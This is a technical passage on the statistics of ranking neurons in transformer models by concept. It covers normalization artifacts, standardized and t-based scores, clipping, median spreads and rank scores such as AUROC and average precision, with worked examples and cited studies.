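In BERT, the hidden state that researchers usually read has already gone through layer normalization's division, gain and offset. Antverg and Belinkov ranked M-BERT coordinates from such states. In a pre-norm model such as Llama, the residual stream has not gone through the division or the gain. Raw scores for "the hidden state" of BERT and of Llama therefore come from different points relative to normalization. The last layer of a pre-norm model needs extra care because a saved vector could come from before or after the final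 normalization.

The two designs also differ in what happens when a researcher folds the gain into the next layer's weights. Multiplying each column of those weights by the corresponding gain gives

$$W(g \odot u) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,u ,$$

where $u$ is the vector after the division and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The next layer computes the same result, so the activations of its MLP neurons stay the same. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream doesn't change either. But a coordinate read at the output of the normalization now has a raw mean difference of $D$ instead of $g_j D$. Two researchers can get different raw rankings from models that make identical predictions, while their correlation rankings agree.

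Folding the gain into the next layer's weights is harder in BERT because a shortcut also adds the normalized vector to that layer's output. Wei and colleagues therefore folded the gain into the weights and applied it separately on the shortcut.

Other designs reduce or avoid the problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and compared several types of normalization. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard pre-norm model and 520 in one that also normalized each block's output. Even an activation of 520 would make the divisor about 8 if the other 4,095 coordinates had a size of 1. A third model replaced normalization with DynamicTanh, which compresses each coordinate separately. It has no shared divisor, so a spike can't shrink the other coordinates at that step. The largest activation in this model was 153.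 All three models predicted text about equally well.

### Remedies for each token

One remedy is to score each coordinate after normalization and the gain, as the next layer receives it. This measures the layer's actual input and limits the size of spikes, but it keeps the differences that normalization creates. In the spike example, the next layer does receive a smaller value for the constant coordinate on some positive tokens, but this doesn't mean that the coordinate itself responds to the concept.

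A researcher can exclude the outlier coordinates when calculating the divisor so that spikes don't affect it. In the original example, the divisor is then 1 on every token, so the constant coordinate stays constant and its mean difference is zero. This method still corrects for tokens whose whole vectors are longer. However, the spike of 1,000 stays at full size in its own coordinate, so extreme tokens can still distort that coordinate's correlation. The method also requires a list of outlier coordinates for each model and layer. Dividing by the token's median magnitude avoids the list, because a few extreme coordinates hardly affect a median.

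A third approach is to compare only tokens with similar norms. In the example with the coordinate that averages 20, grouping tokens so that their divisors differ by at most 1% reduces the false difference from about 0.48 to at most about 0.1 within each group. Tokens with massive activations often have no ordinary tokens of similar norm to match, so most of them will drop out of the comparison.

Matching on the full norm can also create false differences. Suppose the concept raises one of 4,096 coordinates from 0 to 30, and every token in the comparison has a root mean square of 1. That coordinate then contributes 900 of the total squared length of 4,096, so the root mean square of the others must be about 12% lower on positive tokens than on negative ones. Matching on a norm that leaves out the coordinate avoids this, but it requires knowing in advance which coordinate responds to the concept.

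Before choosing a remedy, a researcher can score $1/R$ as if it were a neuron. If $1/R$ has the same distribution in both classes, dividing by $R$ can't by itself create a class difference in a coordinate unrelated to $R$. If $1/R$ separates the classes well, high scores for coordinates with large means and little variation are suspect.

Published tests of related methods measure how much quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, degrades the model, not how well a ranking identifies neurons. Wei and colleagues rounded BERT's normalized activations to six bits and measured their cosine similarity to the exact values. It ranged from 93.3% to 98.6% across layers, and from 98.7% to 99.4% when they removed the gain before rounding. In *FPTQuant*, rescaling each token by the norm of its residual vector greatly reduced outliers inside the MLP. These results show that gains and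 residual norms contribute to extreme values, but a method that makes numbers easier to round may not give a better ranking.

A researcher could test this more directly by ranking the same MLP neurons in the GPT-2 models with and without layer normalization, then checking whether those that lose their high scores respond to the concept or only to the size of the token's vector. At least some neurons can be compared one by one, because *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found the same confidence neurons in all versions of the model.

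## Standardized scores and where they fail

Layer normalization rescales each token, which leaves some neurons with a far larger spread than others. Standardization rescales each neuron instead. A researcher calculates a neuron's mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ on the training tokens, which are the ones used to choose neurons, and replaces every activation $x$ with its z-score, $(x-m)/s$. The standardized score is the difference between the classes' average z-scores:

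$$\frac{m_1 - m}{s} - \frac{m_0 - m}{s} = \frac{D}{s} .$$

In the earlier example with eight tokens, coordinate A scores 0.44 and coordinate B scores 1.63, exactly twice their correlations with the label. Since $D/s$ is the correlation divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, ranking by absolute standardized difference gives the same order as ranking by absolute correlation.

As with the correlation, a few extreme tokens can therefore inflate $s$ and give a good detector a low standardized score. The score also cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for balanced classes and 3.2 when 11% of the tokens are positive.

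Subtracting the mean has no effect on the score, because the mean cancels. Only dividing by $s$ changes the score, and it also affects probes that penalize large weights. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) describes a preliminary experiment with one such probe, a linear classifier that selects the neurons most relevant to parts of speech. With z-scored activations, the classifier selected more neurons from the embedding layer than from any other, and relatively few from the first layer. If activations in the embedding layer are smaller than those in later layers, a penalty would have made the classifier less likely to select those neurons before standardization. The change in selection shows that a conclusion about where a model stores grammar can depend on a preprocessing step, but it doesn't show which selection is better.

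### Which deviation to divide by

The overall standard deviation includes the difference between the classes, so a neuron that separates them well has a larger $s$ for that reason. Cohen's $d$ avoids this by dividing by the pooled within-class deviation $w$. Since $s^2 = w^2 + p(1-p)D^2$,

$$\frac{D}{s} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}} .$$

The right-hand side rises whenever $d$ does, so the two scores rank neurons identically, but the overall version puts the best neurons closer together. With balanced classes, $d$ values of 1, 2 and 5 become 0.89, 1.41 and 1.86. The overall version also changes with the class balance. When $d$ is 1.5, the overall version is 1.20 in a balanced dataset and 1.36 in one with 11% positives, so Cohen's $d$ is easier to compare between datasets.

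Welch's t-statistic, by contrast, can give a different order. Let $w_1$ be the neuron's standard deviation on tokens with the concept and $w_0$ its standard deviation on the rest. The pooled and Welch versions are

$$t_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{D\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{p\,w_1^2 + (1-p)\,w_0^2}}, \qquad t_{\text{Welch}} = \frac{D\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{(1-p)\,w_1^2 + p\,w_0^2}} .$$

The formulas differ only in that the weights on the two variances are swapped. This makes no difference when the classes are balanced. When the concept is rare, the pooled version depends mostly on the spread among negative tokens, and Welch's version mostly on the spread among positive ones. The following example has 10% positives and two neurons whose values are bell-shaped within each class.

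| | Varies mainly on positive tokens | Varies mainly on negative tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation on positive tokens | 3 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation on negative tokens | 0.5 | 3 |
| Mean difference | 2 | 2 |
| Divided by the pooled deviation | 1.89 | 0.70 |
| Divided by the deviation with Welch's weights | 0.70 | 1.89 |
| Divided by the deviation with equal weights | 0.93 | 0.93 |
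| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The two neurons have the same AUROC, yet both weighted scores rank one far above the other. Averaging the two variances with equal weights gives the neurons the same score, and for neurons with bell-shaped activation distributions it always produces the same ranking as AUROC, whatever the class balance. The pooled version can still be the right choice. Many researchers are looking for neurons that are quiet when the concept is absent and active to varying degrees when it is present, and Welch's version penalizes that variation.

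*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looks for neurons that distinguish original prose from AI-generated prose, calculates all three kinds of score. It ranks neurons by absolute Cohen's $d$ and keeps the top 500. It also records each neuron's correlation with the text category, which would put the neurons in the same order. The paper uses Welch's $t$ to test significance, with a threshold of about $10^{-8}$ to allow for 98,304 comparisons.

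That threshold is easy to pass with a large sample, because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With 100,000 independent tokens in balanced classes, a neuron passes it with a $d$ of only 0.036, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so the test also overstates the significance.

### The post-processing experiment

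The best-known evidence for standardizing transformer activations comes from Timkey and van Schijndel, who tested whether standardizing makes cosine similarity agree better with human judgements of word similarity. They used GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and four sets of human ratings (RG65, WS353, SimLex999 and SimVerb3500) with 4,577 usable word pairs in total. A transformer gives a word a different vector in every sentence, so they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each layer, they correlated the cosine similarities with the human ratings and averaged the correlations over the four sets.

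They compared the original vectors with four processed versions.

| Method | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardization | Subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation | Best overall; consistent gains except in BERT's early layers |
| Mean removal | Subtracts each coordinate's mean | Substantial gains in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
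| Removal of top components | Subtracts the mean, then removes the seven directions in which the vectors vary most | Generally effective, but poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Ranks | Replaces each value with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector | Gains in all layers of all models, but often smaller than those of standardization or removing components |

Mean removal failed where the rogue dimensions had exceptionally high variance. For example, suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 40 and the other 767 have standard deviations of 0.5. After mean removal, the large coordinate still contributes 89% of the average squared length of a vector. After standardization, it contributes 1/768, the same as every other coordinate.

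Removing components requires tuning how many to remove. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing only the first component worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components gave no significant improvement, however many were removed. Standardization doesn't require this choice, but it does require a corpus to estimate the means and standard deviations. Ranking the coordinates requires only the vector itself.

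After standardization, similarities in the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as those in the middle layers, if not better. The raw similarities in the last layers agree poorly with human ratings, which earlier work had taken as a sign that late layers specialize in the training task and lose general information about meaning. The late layers still contained that information, but a few coordinates dominated the raw similarities and obscured it.

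None of this tests neuron ranking, because a neuron's score doesn't depend on the other coordinates. The individual methods don't carry over directly either. Mean removal helped in most of these models, but it can't change a mean-difference score. Ranking the coordinates of one vector is a different operation from ranking one neuron's values over tokens. Removing components mixes the coordinates, so the result no longer describes individual neurons. However, a coordinate with a modest spread can hold useful information that a scale-sensitive measure will miss, and that finding does apply to neuron ranking.

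A later test found a smaller effect. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, compared two-word phrases such as "eager beaver" with synonyms such as "hard worker", in English and Portuguese. They calculated the similarities before and after standardization and correlated the two sets. Most correlations were above 0.85, and the lowest was 0.65, for LLaMA2 on English sentences with little context. Standardization therefore left the order of the similarities mostly unchanged.

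He, Garcia and colleagues didn't check whether the standardized similarities agreed better with human judgements, so this isn't a replication. They also describe standardizing the top three rogue dimensions in the main text but every dimension in the appendix. The effect may be small because they placed the phrase and its synonym in the same sentence, so a coordinate that tracks position or punctuation would have had nearly the same value for both.

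### Deviations borrowed from another corpus

A researcher can also take the standard deviation from a separate sample of ordinary text. Every concept then has the same unit, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations on ordinary text whether the concept is French or the past tense. But the score is no longer equivalent to a correlation, because $s$ and $D$ come from different tokens.

An MLP neuron might be either off, at zero, or on, at some value $v$. Suppose it is on for 0.1% of general text, 5% of the positive tokens in a balanced probing dataset and none of the negative ones. Its mean difference is $0.05v$ and its standard deviation on general text is $v\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999}$, or $0.0316v$, so its standardized score is 1.58. It therefore ranks above a neuron with bell-shaped activations whose class means are 1.5 standard deviations apart and whose AUROC is 0.86. The on-off neuron's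 AUROC is only 0.525, because its activation is zero on 95% of the positive tokens, the same as on every negative token.

Standard deviations from the probing dataset itself give the on-off neuron a score of 0.32 and the bell-shaped neuron a score of 1.20. Using standard deviations from general text also removes the ceiling of 2, so a neuron that fires more rarely in general text scores higher for the same weak response.

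| Share of general text on which the neuron is on | Standardized score |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 1.58 |
| 0.01% | 5.0 |
| 0.001% | 15.8 |

Estimates of the standard deviation are also unreliable for rare neurons. In a reference sample of 10,000 tokens, a neuron that is on for 0.01% of tokens will be on once on average, and has a 37% chance of never being on. In that case its estimated standard deviation is zero, and its score is infinite if it later turns on.

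The high score does reflect a link to the concept, since the neuron is on 50 times as often for positive tokens as for general text. If the concept makes up 1% of general text, half the tokens that activate the neuron there are instances of the concept, which would make it worth examining as a detector of some narrow part of the concept. But it would be a poor first choice for a sparse probe, which has to classify all the tokens.

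The opposite error happens when the reference text contains extreme tokens that the probing dataset leaves out. If a residual-stream coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.3 on ordinary tokens and spikes to 2,557 once in every 4,096 reference tokens, its standard deviation over the reference text is about 40. A class difference of 0.6 then scores 0.015 instead of 2.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, uses borrowed deviations with more care than most. He studied how the 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, respond to elements of the Python language. For the "for" loop, the positive prompts contain real loops, while the negative prompts have the word "for" in a comment, a string, a name or another grammatical role. The deviations come from a third set of prompts, which contain ordinary code. A neuron's usual activity depends on where it is read, so Wilam estimated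 a separate mean and deviation for each of 20 kinds of position (four token classes combined with five bands of the prompt's length).

The choice of reference affected which neurons ranked highest. When Wilam merged the 20 groups into coarser ones, the top 5% of neurons overlapped with the original top 5% by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on the grouping. To see how much of the difference was noise, he compared the top neurons from two independently generated sets of prompts. For 78 to 167 of the 169 language elements, changing the reference replaced more neurons than changing the prompts.

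Neither reference is clearly correct. At the end of training, disabling the neurons selected with 20 groups raised the model's loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the usual unit of prediction error) more than disabling random neurons did. With a single group for all positions, the median difference was 0.73 nats. Wilam expected this larger effect because a single group also selects neurons that are large only because of their position, and disabling large neurons does more damage.

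A fine grouping can also make scores depend on prompt length, because adding code before a construct can push it into a later fifth of the prompt, where a different deviation applies. For "with" statements, 55% of neurons were sensitive to prompt length. When Wilam kept the reference group fixed, 40% still were, so the change of group explains only part of the sensitivity.

Standardized scores also mislead in comparisons across training. Between an early checkpoint and the end of pretraining, the overall size of the raw response to "for" fell from 184.5 to 96.0, but its standardized size rose slightly, from 239.6 to 251.5, because the neurons' ordinary deviations had also shrunk. Raw size fell for 148 of the 169 language elements, and standardized size rose for 144. Wilam therefore uses standardized values to decide which neurons respond and raw values to measure the size of the response.

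### Clipping

A researcher can also clip the activations before calculating the means and standard deviations. If a neuron's activations have a bell-shaped distribution, clipping them at the 1st and 99th percentiles reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Both high and low values should be clipped, since one of the two activations largest in magnitude in LLaMA2-7B is negative.

The choice of percentile determines which rare activations are clipped. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile removes a spike that occurs on one token in 4,096 but keeps the signal of a neuron that is active on only 0.5% of tokens, which clipping at the 99th would remove. But no percentile can separate a spike on 0.4% of tokens from a useful neuron that is active on 0.4% of tokens, because clipping depends only on how rare a value is.

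The limits must also come from suitable data. The on-off neuron's 99th percentile on general text is zero, so clipping at that value would set all its activations in the probing dataset to zero, although it is active on 5% of the positives. Separate limits for the two classes would be worse, because the clipping itself could create a difference between them.

### Median-based spread

The median absolute deviation is the median distance of a neuron's values from their median. A few extreme tokens hardly change it. If the values follow a normal distribution, multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation.

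But replacing only the denominator can make the ranking worse. In the earlier masking example, a good detector has a true mean difference of 2 and four tokens with spikes of 1,000. Its median-based spread is about 1.56. If the spikes are split evenly between the classes, the score is the correct 1.28. If three of the four are in the positive class, the mean difference is 5.96 and the score rises to 3.8. If three are in the negative class, the score is −1.3 and the neuron appears to respond to the absence of the concept. With the ordinary standard deviation, the same spikes also inflate the denominator, which lowers the neuron's rank instead of raising it. A researcher who uses a median-based spread therefore needs a numerator that also resists spikes, such as the difference between class medians or between means of clipped values.

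Scores that divide by the median absolute deviation can fail on sparse neurons. If a neuron is exactly zero on more than half of all tokens, its median absolute deviation is zero and the score is undefined. GELU neurons are rarely exactly zero, but their values can cluster so closely that the spread is tiny and the score is inflated. Suppose a neuron's values have a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero, except that it reaches 3 on 6% of positive tokens and 4% of negative ones. Its AUROC is only 0.51, but its median-based spread is about 0.053, so it scores 1.1. A bell-shaped neuron with an AUROC of 0.76 scores 0.9. With the ordinary standard deviation, the sparse neuron would score 0.09.

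Median-based spreads are therefore better suited to residual-stream coordinates, most of which vary on every token, than to MLP neurons.

### A constant in the denominator

Biologists met the problem of tiny denominators when they began measuring thousands of genes at once. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, introduced a score that adds a positive constant to the denominator of the t-statistic. Applied to neurons, with the standard deviation in place of the standard error, it becomes

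$$\frac{D}{s + c} .$$

*Systematic Analysis of the Gene Expression in the Livers of Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis* explains that the constant is meant to make the distribution of scores independent of a gene's expression level, so that researchers can compare scores across all genes. Without it, a gene with a very small measured spread can score highly on a negligible difference. *Genome-Wide Expression Profiling Identifies Type 1 Interferon Response Pathways in Active Tuberculosis*, which calls it the "fudge constant", describes grouping the genes by spread and choosing the value that removes any trend in the scores across the groups.

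For neurons, the constant restores some of the dependence on scale that standardization removed. A constant of zero leaves the standardized ranking unchanged, and as the constant grows, the ranking approaches that of the raw mean difference. The table uses a constant of 0.1 for neurons, with standard deviations taken from general text.

| Neuron | AUROC | Raw difference | Score without constant | Score with constant of 0.1 |
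| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell-shaped, deviation 1 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| Bell-shaped, deviation 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| On-off, reaching 1 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| On-off, reaching 100 | 0.525 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

The constant demotes the weak on-off neuron, but it also demotes a good detector with small activations. It barely affects an on-off neuron with large activations, which still ranks first. Using standard deviations computed on the probing dataset solves the problem for both on-off neurons without a constant.

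A single constant didn't always work well enough in gene studies either. *Prediction of LDL cholesterol response to statin using transcriptomic and genetic variation* reports that it didn't fully stabilize the variance of the scores, which made the relevant genes hard to identify, so the researchers developed another procedure. Small spreads also have different causes in genes and neurons. A gene study may have only a few dozen samples, so a spread can be small by chance. Chance matters much less for a neuron that is active on most of several thousand tokens, and the main problem is neurons that are almost always silent.

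A milder option is to set a floor, which raises any deviation below a minimum to that minimum and leaves the rest unchanged. Wilam tried three ways of setting the floor, and none changed the overall pattern of scores by more than 3.5% of the difference between two independent sets of prompts. The scores of individual neurons at the floor could still change a good deal, and he treats readings of those neurons with caution.

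### A sound procedure

The following steps avoid most of these failures.

1. Divide the data into training and test sets by text, so that tokens from one text don't appear in both.
2. Drop the first token of each text, and any others known to have massive activations, from both classes and from any reference text.
3. Calculate each neuron's mean and deviation on the training tokens, with both classes included, and use the same values for the test tokens. Keep activations in at least 32-bit precision. A coordinate near 180 in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can take only whole-number values, which would destroy a spread of 0.3.
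4. List separately any neuron that is active on fewer than about 20 training tokens. Its deviation is too uncertain for a score to mean much.
5. Rank the rest by $|D|/s$. If the concept is rare, repeat the ranking with equal weights on the two class variances, and look at the neurons that move most.
6. Repeat it again with activations clipped at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. A neuron that rises sharply had probably been hidden by extreme tokens, and one that falls sharply owed its place to them.
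7. Shuffle the labels several times and score the neurons again, moving whole texts together if the label applies to a text. The scores should then have about the same spread for all neurons. With deviations from general text, the on-off neuron's shuffled scores would vary about five times as much as those of a neuron that is equally variable in both datasets, which would expose the faulty denominator.
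8. For the top neurons, report the raw difference and the AUROC on test tokens next to the standardized score, and read the tokens on which each neuron is most active.

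## Rank-based scores and where they fail

A rank-based score uses the order of a neuron's activations but not their size. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate as its threshold changes.

### Counting pairs

To calculate AUROC, a researcher pairs every positive token with every negative token. A pair scores one point if the positive token has the higher activation and half a point if the activations are equal. AUROC is the total score divided by the number of pairs. In the earlier example with eight tokens, coordinate B had the values 3, 2, 2 and 1 on tokens with the concept and 1, 0, 0 and −1 on tokens without it, so there are 16 pairs.

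| Positive token | Lower negatives | Equal negatives | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |

The total is 15.5, so the AUROC is 15.5/16, or 0.97. Coordinate A's four positive tokens earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, for an AUROC of 0.63.

The total number of points is the Mann-Whitney statistic $U$, from a test that statisticians also call the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. A researcher can get it by sorting instead of counting pairs. Rank all the tokens from lowest to highest, give equal values their average rank, and let $R_1$ be the sum of the ranks of the $n_1$ positive tokens. With $n_0$ negative tokens,

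$$U = R_1 - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0} .$$

Coordinate B's positive tokens have ranks 8, 6.5, 6.5 and 4.5, which add up to 25.5. Subtracting 10 gives 15.5 again. Sorting matters for large datasets because 50,000 tokens per class would make 2.5 billion pairs to compare.

To include neurons that go quiet at the concept, a ranking has to use the distance of AUROC from 0.5.

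### What doesn't change the order

A neuron's AUROC depends only on the order of its values, so any strictly increasing transformation, such as multiplying them by 100, adding a constant or cubing them, leaves it unchanged. An outlier dimension therefore gains no advantage from its scale. A negative gain reverses the order, which turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

A model's nonlinearity is not always an increasing function, however. GELU's output falls as its input rises toward about −0.75, then rises. Suppose an MLP neuron's input is −1 on every positive token and −3 on every negative one. The AUROC is 1 before GELU. GELU maps these inputs to −0.16 and −0.004, which reverses their order, so the AUROC after GELU is 0. With ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, all the tokens tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

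A single extreme token has little effect on AUROC, because moving a positive token from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes it by at most $1/n_1$, or 0.002 with 500 positives. The next table uses the good detector from the masking example, with 500 ordinary tokens per class and four added spikes of 1,000.

| Spikes with the concept | Spikes without it | Correlation | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
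| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.921 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.016 | 0.916 |

Ranks don't correct anything that changes the order of the tokens, such as layer normalization's division by each token's own size.

### Spearman correlation and ties

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the ranks of two variables. When one variable is a yes-or-no label, it equals the Pearson correlation between the label and the ranks of the activations. The positive tokens' average rank exceeds the negative tokens' by $n(\mathrm{AUROC} - \frac{1}{2})$. Without ties, the ranks run from 1 to $n$ and have a standard deviation of about $n/\sqrt{12}$ for every neuron. Substituting both into the earlier formula for $r$ gives

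$$r_S \approx \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\big(\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) .$$

On a single dataset, Spearman correlation and AUROC rank neurons in the same order if the neurons' activations have no ties. Spearman values look misleadingly low, because even a perfect detector reaches only 0.87 with balanced classes and 0.54 when 11% of examples are positive.

Ties break this equivalence. ReLU neurons often tie at zero, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder (its learned features) are usually zero on almost all tokens. If a share $z$ of the tokens have the value zero, they all receive the same rank, so the ranks vary less and

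$$r_S \approx \sqrt{\frac{12\,p(1-p)}{1-z^3}}\,\big(\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) .$$

For a latent that is zero on 97.5% of tokens, the square root is 3.7 times larger than for a neuron without ties. If the latent fires on 5% of the positives and none of the negatives in a balanced dataset, its AUROC is 0.525 and its Spearman correlation is 0.16. A neuron without ties would need an AUROC of 0.59 to have the same Spearman correlation.

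Ties are also a common source of bugs. An ordinary sorting routine gives equal values different positions, often in file order. If all the positive examples come last, a latent that never fires gets an AUROC of 1 instead of 0.5. Running the code on a column of zeros exposes this error.

### Precise neurons that rarely fire

If a latent fires on a share $a$ of positive tokens and a share $b$ of negative ones, always at the same strength, then

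$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} .$$

With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at zero, this gives the AUROC of 0.525 above, even though every token on which the latent fires has the concept. The high-variance coordinate from the earlier example ranks higher, with an AUROC of 0.53. Among the 2.5% of tokens with that coordinate's highest values, only about 56% have the concept.

AUROC limits the influence of a rare spike in the same way. If 5% of the positive tokens are first tokens with a massive activation, the AUROC is also about 0.525 for a coordinate that is otherwise unrelated to the concept. The order of the values alone cannot distinguish a spike unrelated to the concept from a narrow, accurate response, so a rank-based score that limits the influence of the spike also rates the accurate response low.

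AUROC also ignores the size of a difference. If a coordinate is 20.001 on every positive token and 20 on every negative one, its AUROC is 1, even if no later layer could use so small a difference. GELU neurons have a similar problem because most of their values cluster near zero. A change from −0.002 to −0.001 can reverse the order of as many positive-negative pairs as a change from 0 to 5. If word frequency shifts those tiny values slightly, the neuron may get a high AUROC without ever firing strongly. The raw difference is small in both cases, so checking it reveals the problem.

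### Average precision and expert units

Average precision gives more weight to the tokens with the highest activations. A researcher sorts the tokens from highest to lowest activation and calculates, at each positive token, the share of tokens up to that point that are positive. The score is the average of these shares. For coordinate A in the example with eight tokens, the shares are 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, so it scores 0.71. Coordinate B scores 0.95. An uninformative neuron scores about $p$, the share of all tokens that are positive, rather than always 0.5.

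The following table compares the rarely firing latent with a neuron whose values are bell-shaped in each class, with means 0.3 standard deviations apart.

| Score | Latent, balanced classes | Bell-shaped neuron, balanced classes | Latent, 11% positives | Bell-shaped neuron, 11% positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.525 | 0.58 | 0.525 | 0.58 |
| Average precision | 0.525 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
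| Spearman correlation | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

AUROC ranks the bell-shaped neuron first whatever the class balance. Average precision does too when the classes are balanced, but it ranks the latent first when the concept is rare. Both correlations rank the latent first in either case.

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) used average precision to search for "expert units", neurons that can detect a concept on their own. They represented each of 1,641 concepts with 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and a similar range of negative ones. For 1,344 concepts, the positive sentences contained a keyword in a particular sense and the negative sentences didn't contain it. For the other 297, the negative sentences contained the same keyword in a different sense. The units were outputs of linear layers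 in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model, so only some were MLP neurons, and those were read before the nonlinearity. Each unit's value for a sentence was its maximum over the tokens.

In RoBERTa-L, almost every concept of the easier kind had a unit with an average precision above 0.90, and the median concept had 7 units above 0.95, out of 221,184. For the harder kind, the best scores varied widely, and many concepts had no good detector. The scores depend heavily on the negative examples, since a unit that responds to the word "note" in any sense can score almost perfectly on the easier task but not on the harder one.

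Suau and colleagues also reported that models with more near-perfect experts did better on standard language tasks, with an average $r^2$ of 0.833. This evidence is weak because each comparison used at most five models and the researchers had chosen the score thresholds to maximize this correlation.

The maximum over tokens was meant to make the scores independent of sentence length, but it tends to be higher in longer sentences. Suppose a neuron's values are independent of the concept and of each other, and every positive sentence has 40 tokens and every negative one 10. The largest of the 50 values in a pair of sentences then falls in the positive sentence 80% of the time, so the neuron would have an AUROC of 0.80 without responding to the concept. With lengths of 25 and 20, the AUROC would be 0.56. Matching sentence lengths across the two classes prevents this.

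### From average precision to AUROC

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) switched to AUROC to find neurons linked to toxic language. They preferred it because an uninformative neuron scores 0.5 whatever the class balance. They used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences and again took each neuron's maximum before the nonlinearity, but this time left out the attention layers.

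AURA multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by $2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$. This halves the output of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 and sets the output of a perfect detector to zero. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce toxic text, AURA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 in seven models. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell by 0.96 in GPT2-XL and rose by between 0.24 and 1.98 in the others.

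A cutoff at 0.5 also includes a great many unrelated neurons. With 500 positive and 2,000 negative sentences, an unrelated neuron's AUROC has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{2501}{12 \times 500 \times 2000}} \approx 0.014 .$$

By chance, about half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity will have an AUROC above 0.5, and the highest among 16,384 of them will be about 0.56. AURA hardly changes most of these neurons, since an AUROC of 0.51 gives a multiplier of 0.98. When Suau and colleagues instead set every neuron above 0.5 to zero in MPT-7B, perplexity rose above 1,000. The cutoff also excludes neurons that are less active on toxic text.

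They compared ranking by average precision with ranking by AUROC in MPT-7B, setting the top neurons from each to zero and measuring toxicity and perplexity. The results were similar. However, the test covered only one concept in one model, and its conditions favoured agreement because a fifth of the sentences were positive and values read before the nonlinearity have few ties. The scores should differ more for rare concepts and for latents that are usually zero.

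Researchers still use both scores. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks MLP neurons by average precision but reads them only at the final token, which avoids the problem with maxima. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models of protein sequences. They first selected neurons by their estimated effect on the completion of a repeated segment, which left 3,394 in one model, and then used AUROC to identify what those neurons respond to. They therefore needed AUROC only to describe neurons they already knew to matter.

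*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) scores latents in a physics model by AUROC and mean difference, then rescores them on separate data. It also compares each candidate with latents that fire about equally often. This control is useful because firing rate limits how high an AUROC can be.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

When a concept is rare, a neuron can have an AUROC close to 1 and still raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on all mentions of cats, which make up 1% of tokens, and half of these mentions are of black cats. With "black cat" as the label, half of the neuron's firings are false alarms, but these are only about 0.5% of the negative tokens. The AUROC is therefore 0.9975, almost the same as the 1 scored by a neuron that fires only on black cats. Average precision is 0.5 for the general cat neuron and 1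 for the black cat neuron, and their correlations with the label are 0.71 and 1.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this kind of weakness in vision and language models. They started with neurons and their best-matching concepts, then removed half of the positive labels at random or added as many false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. A separate test used neurons whose concepts were known, such as those in a model's final classification layer, and checked whether correct neuron-concept pairs scored higher than incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result.

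| Score | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels | Result on known concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Average precision | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare concepts. Spearman correlation does especially badly because its value depends mainly on the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

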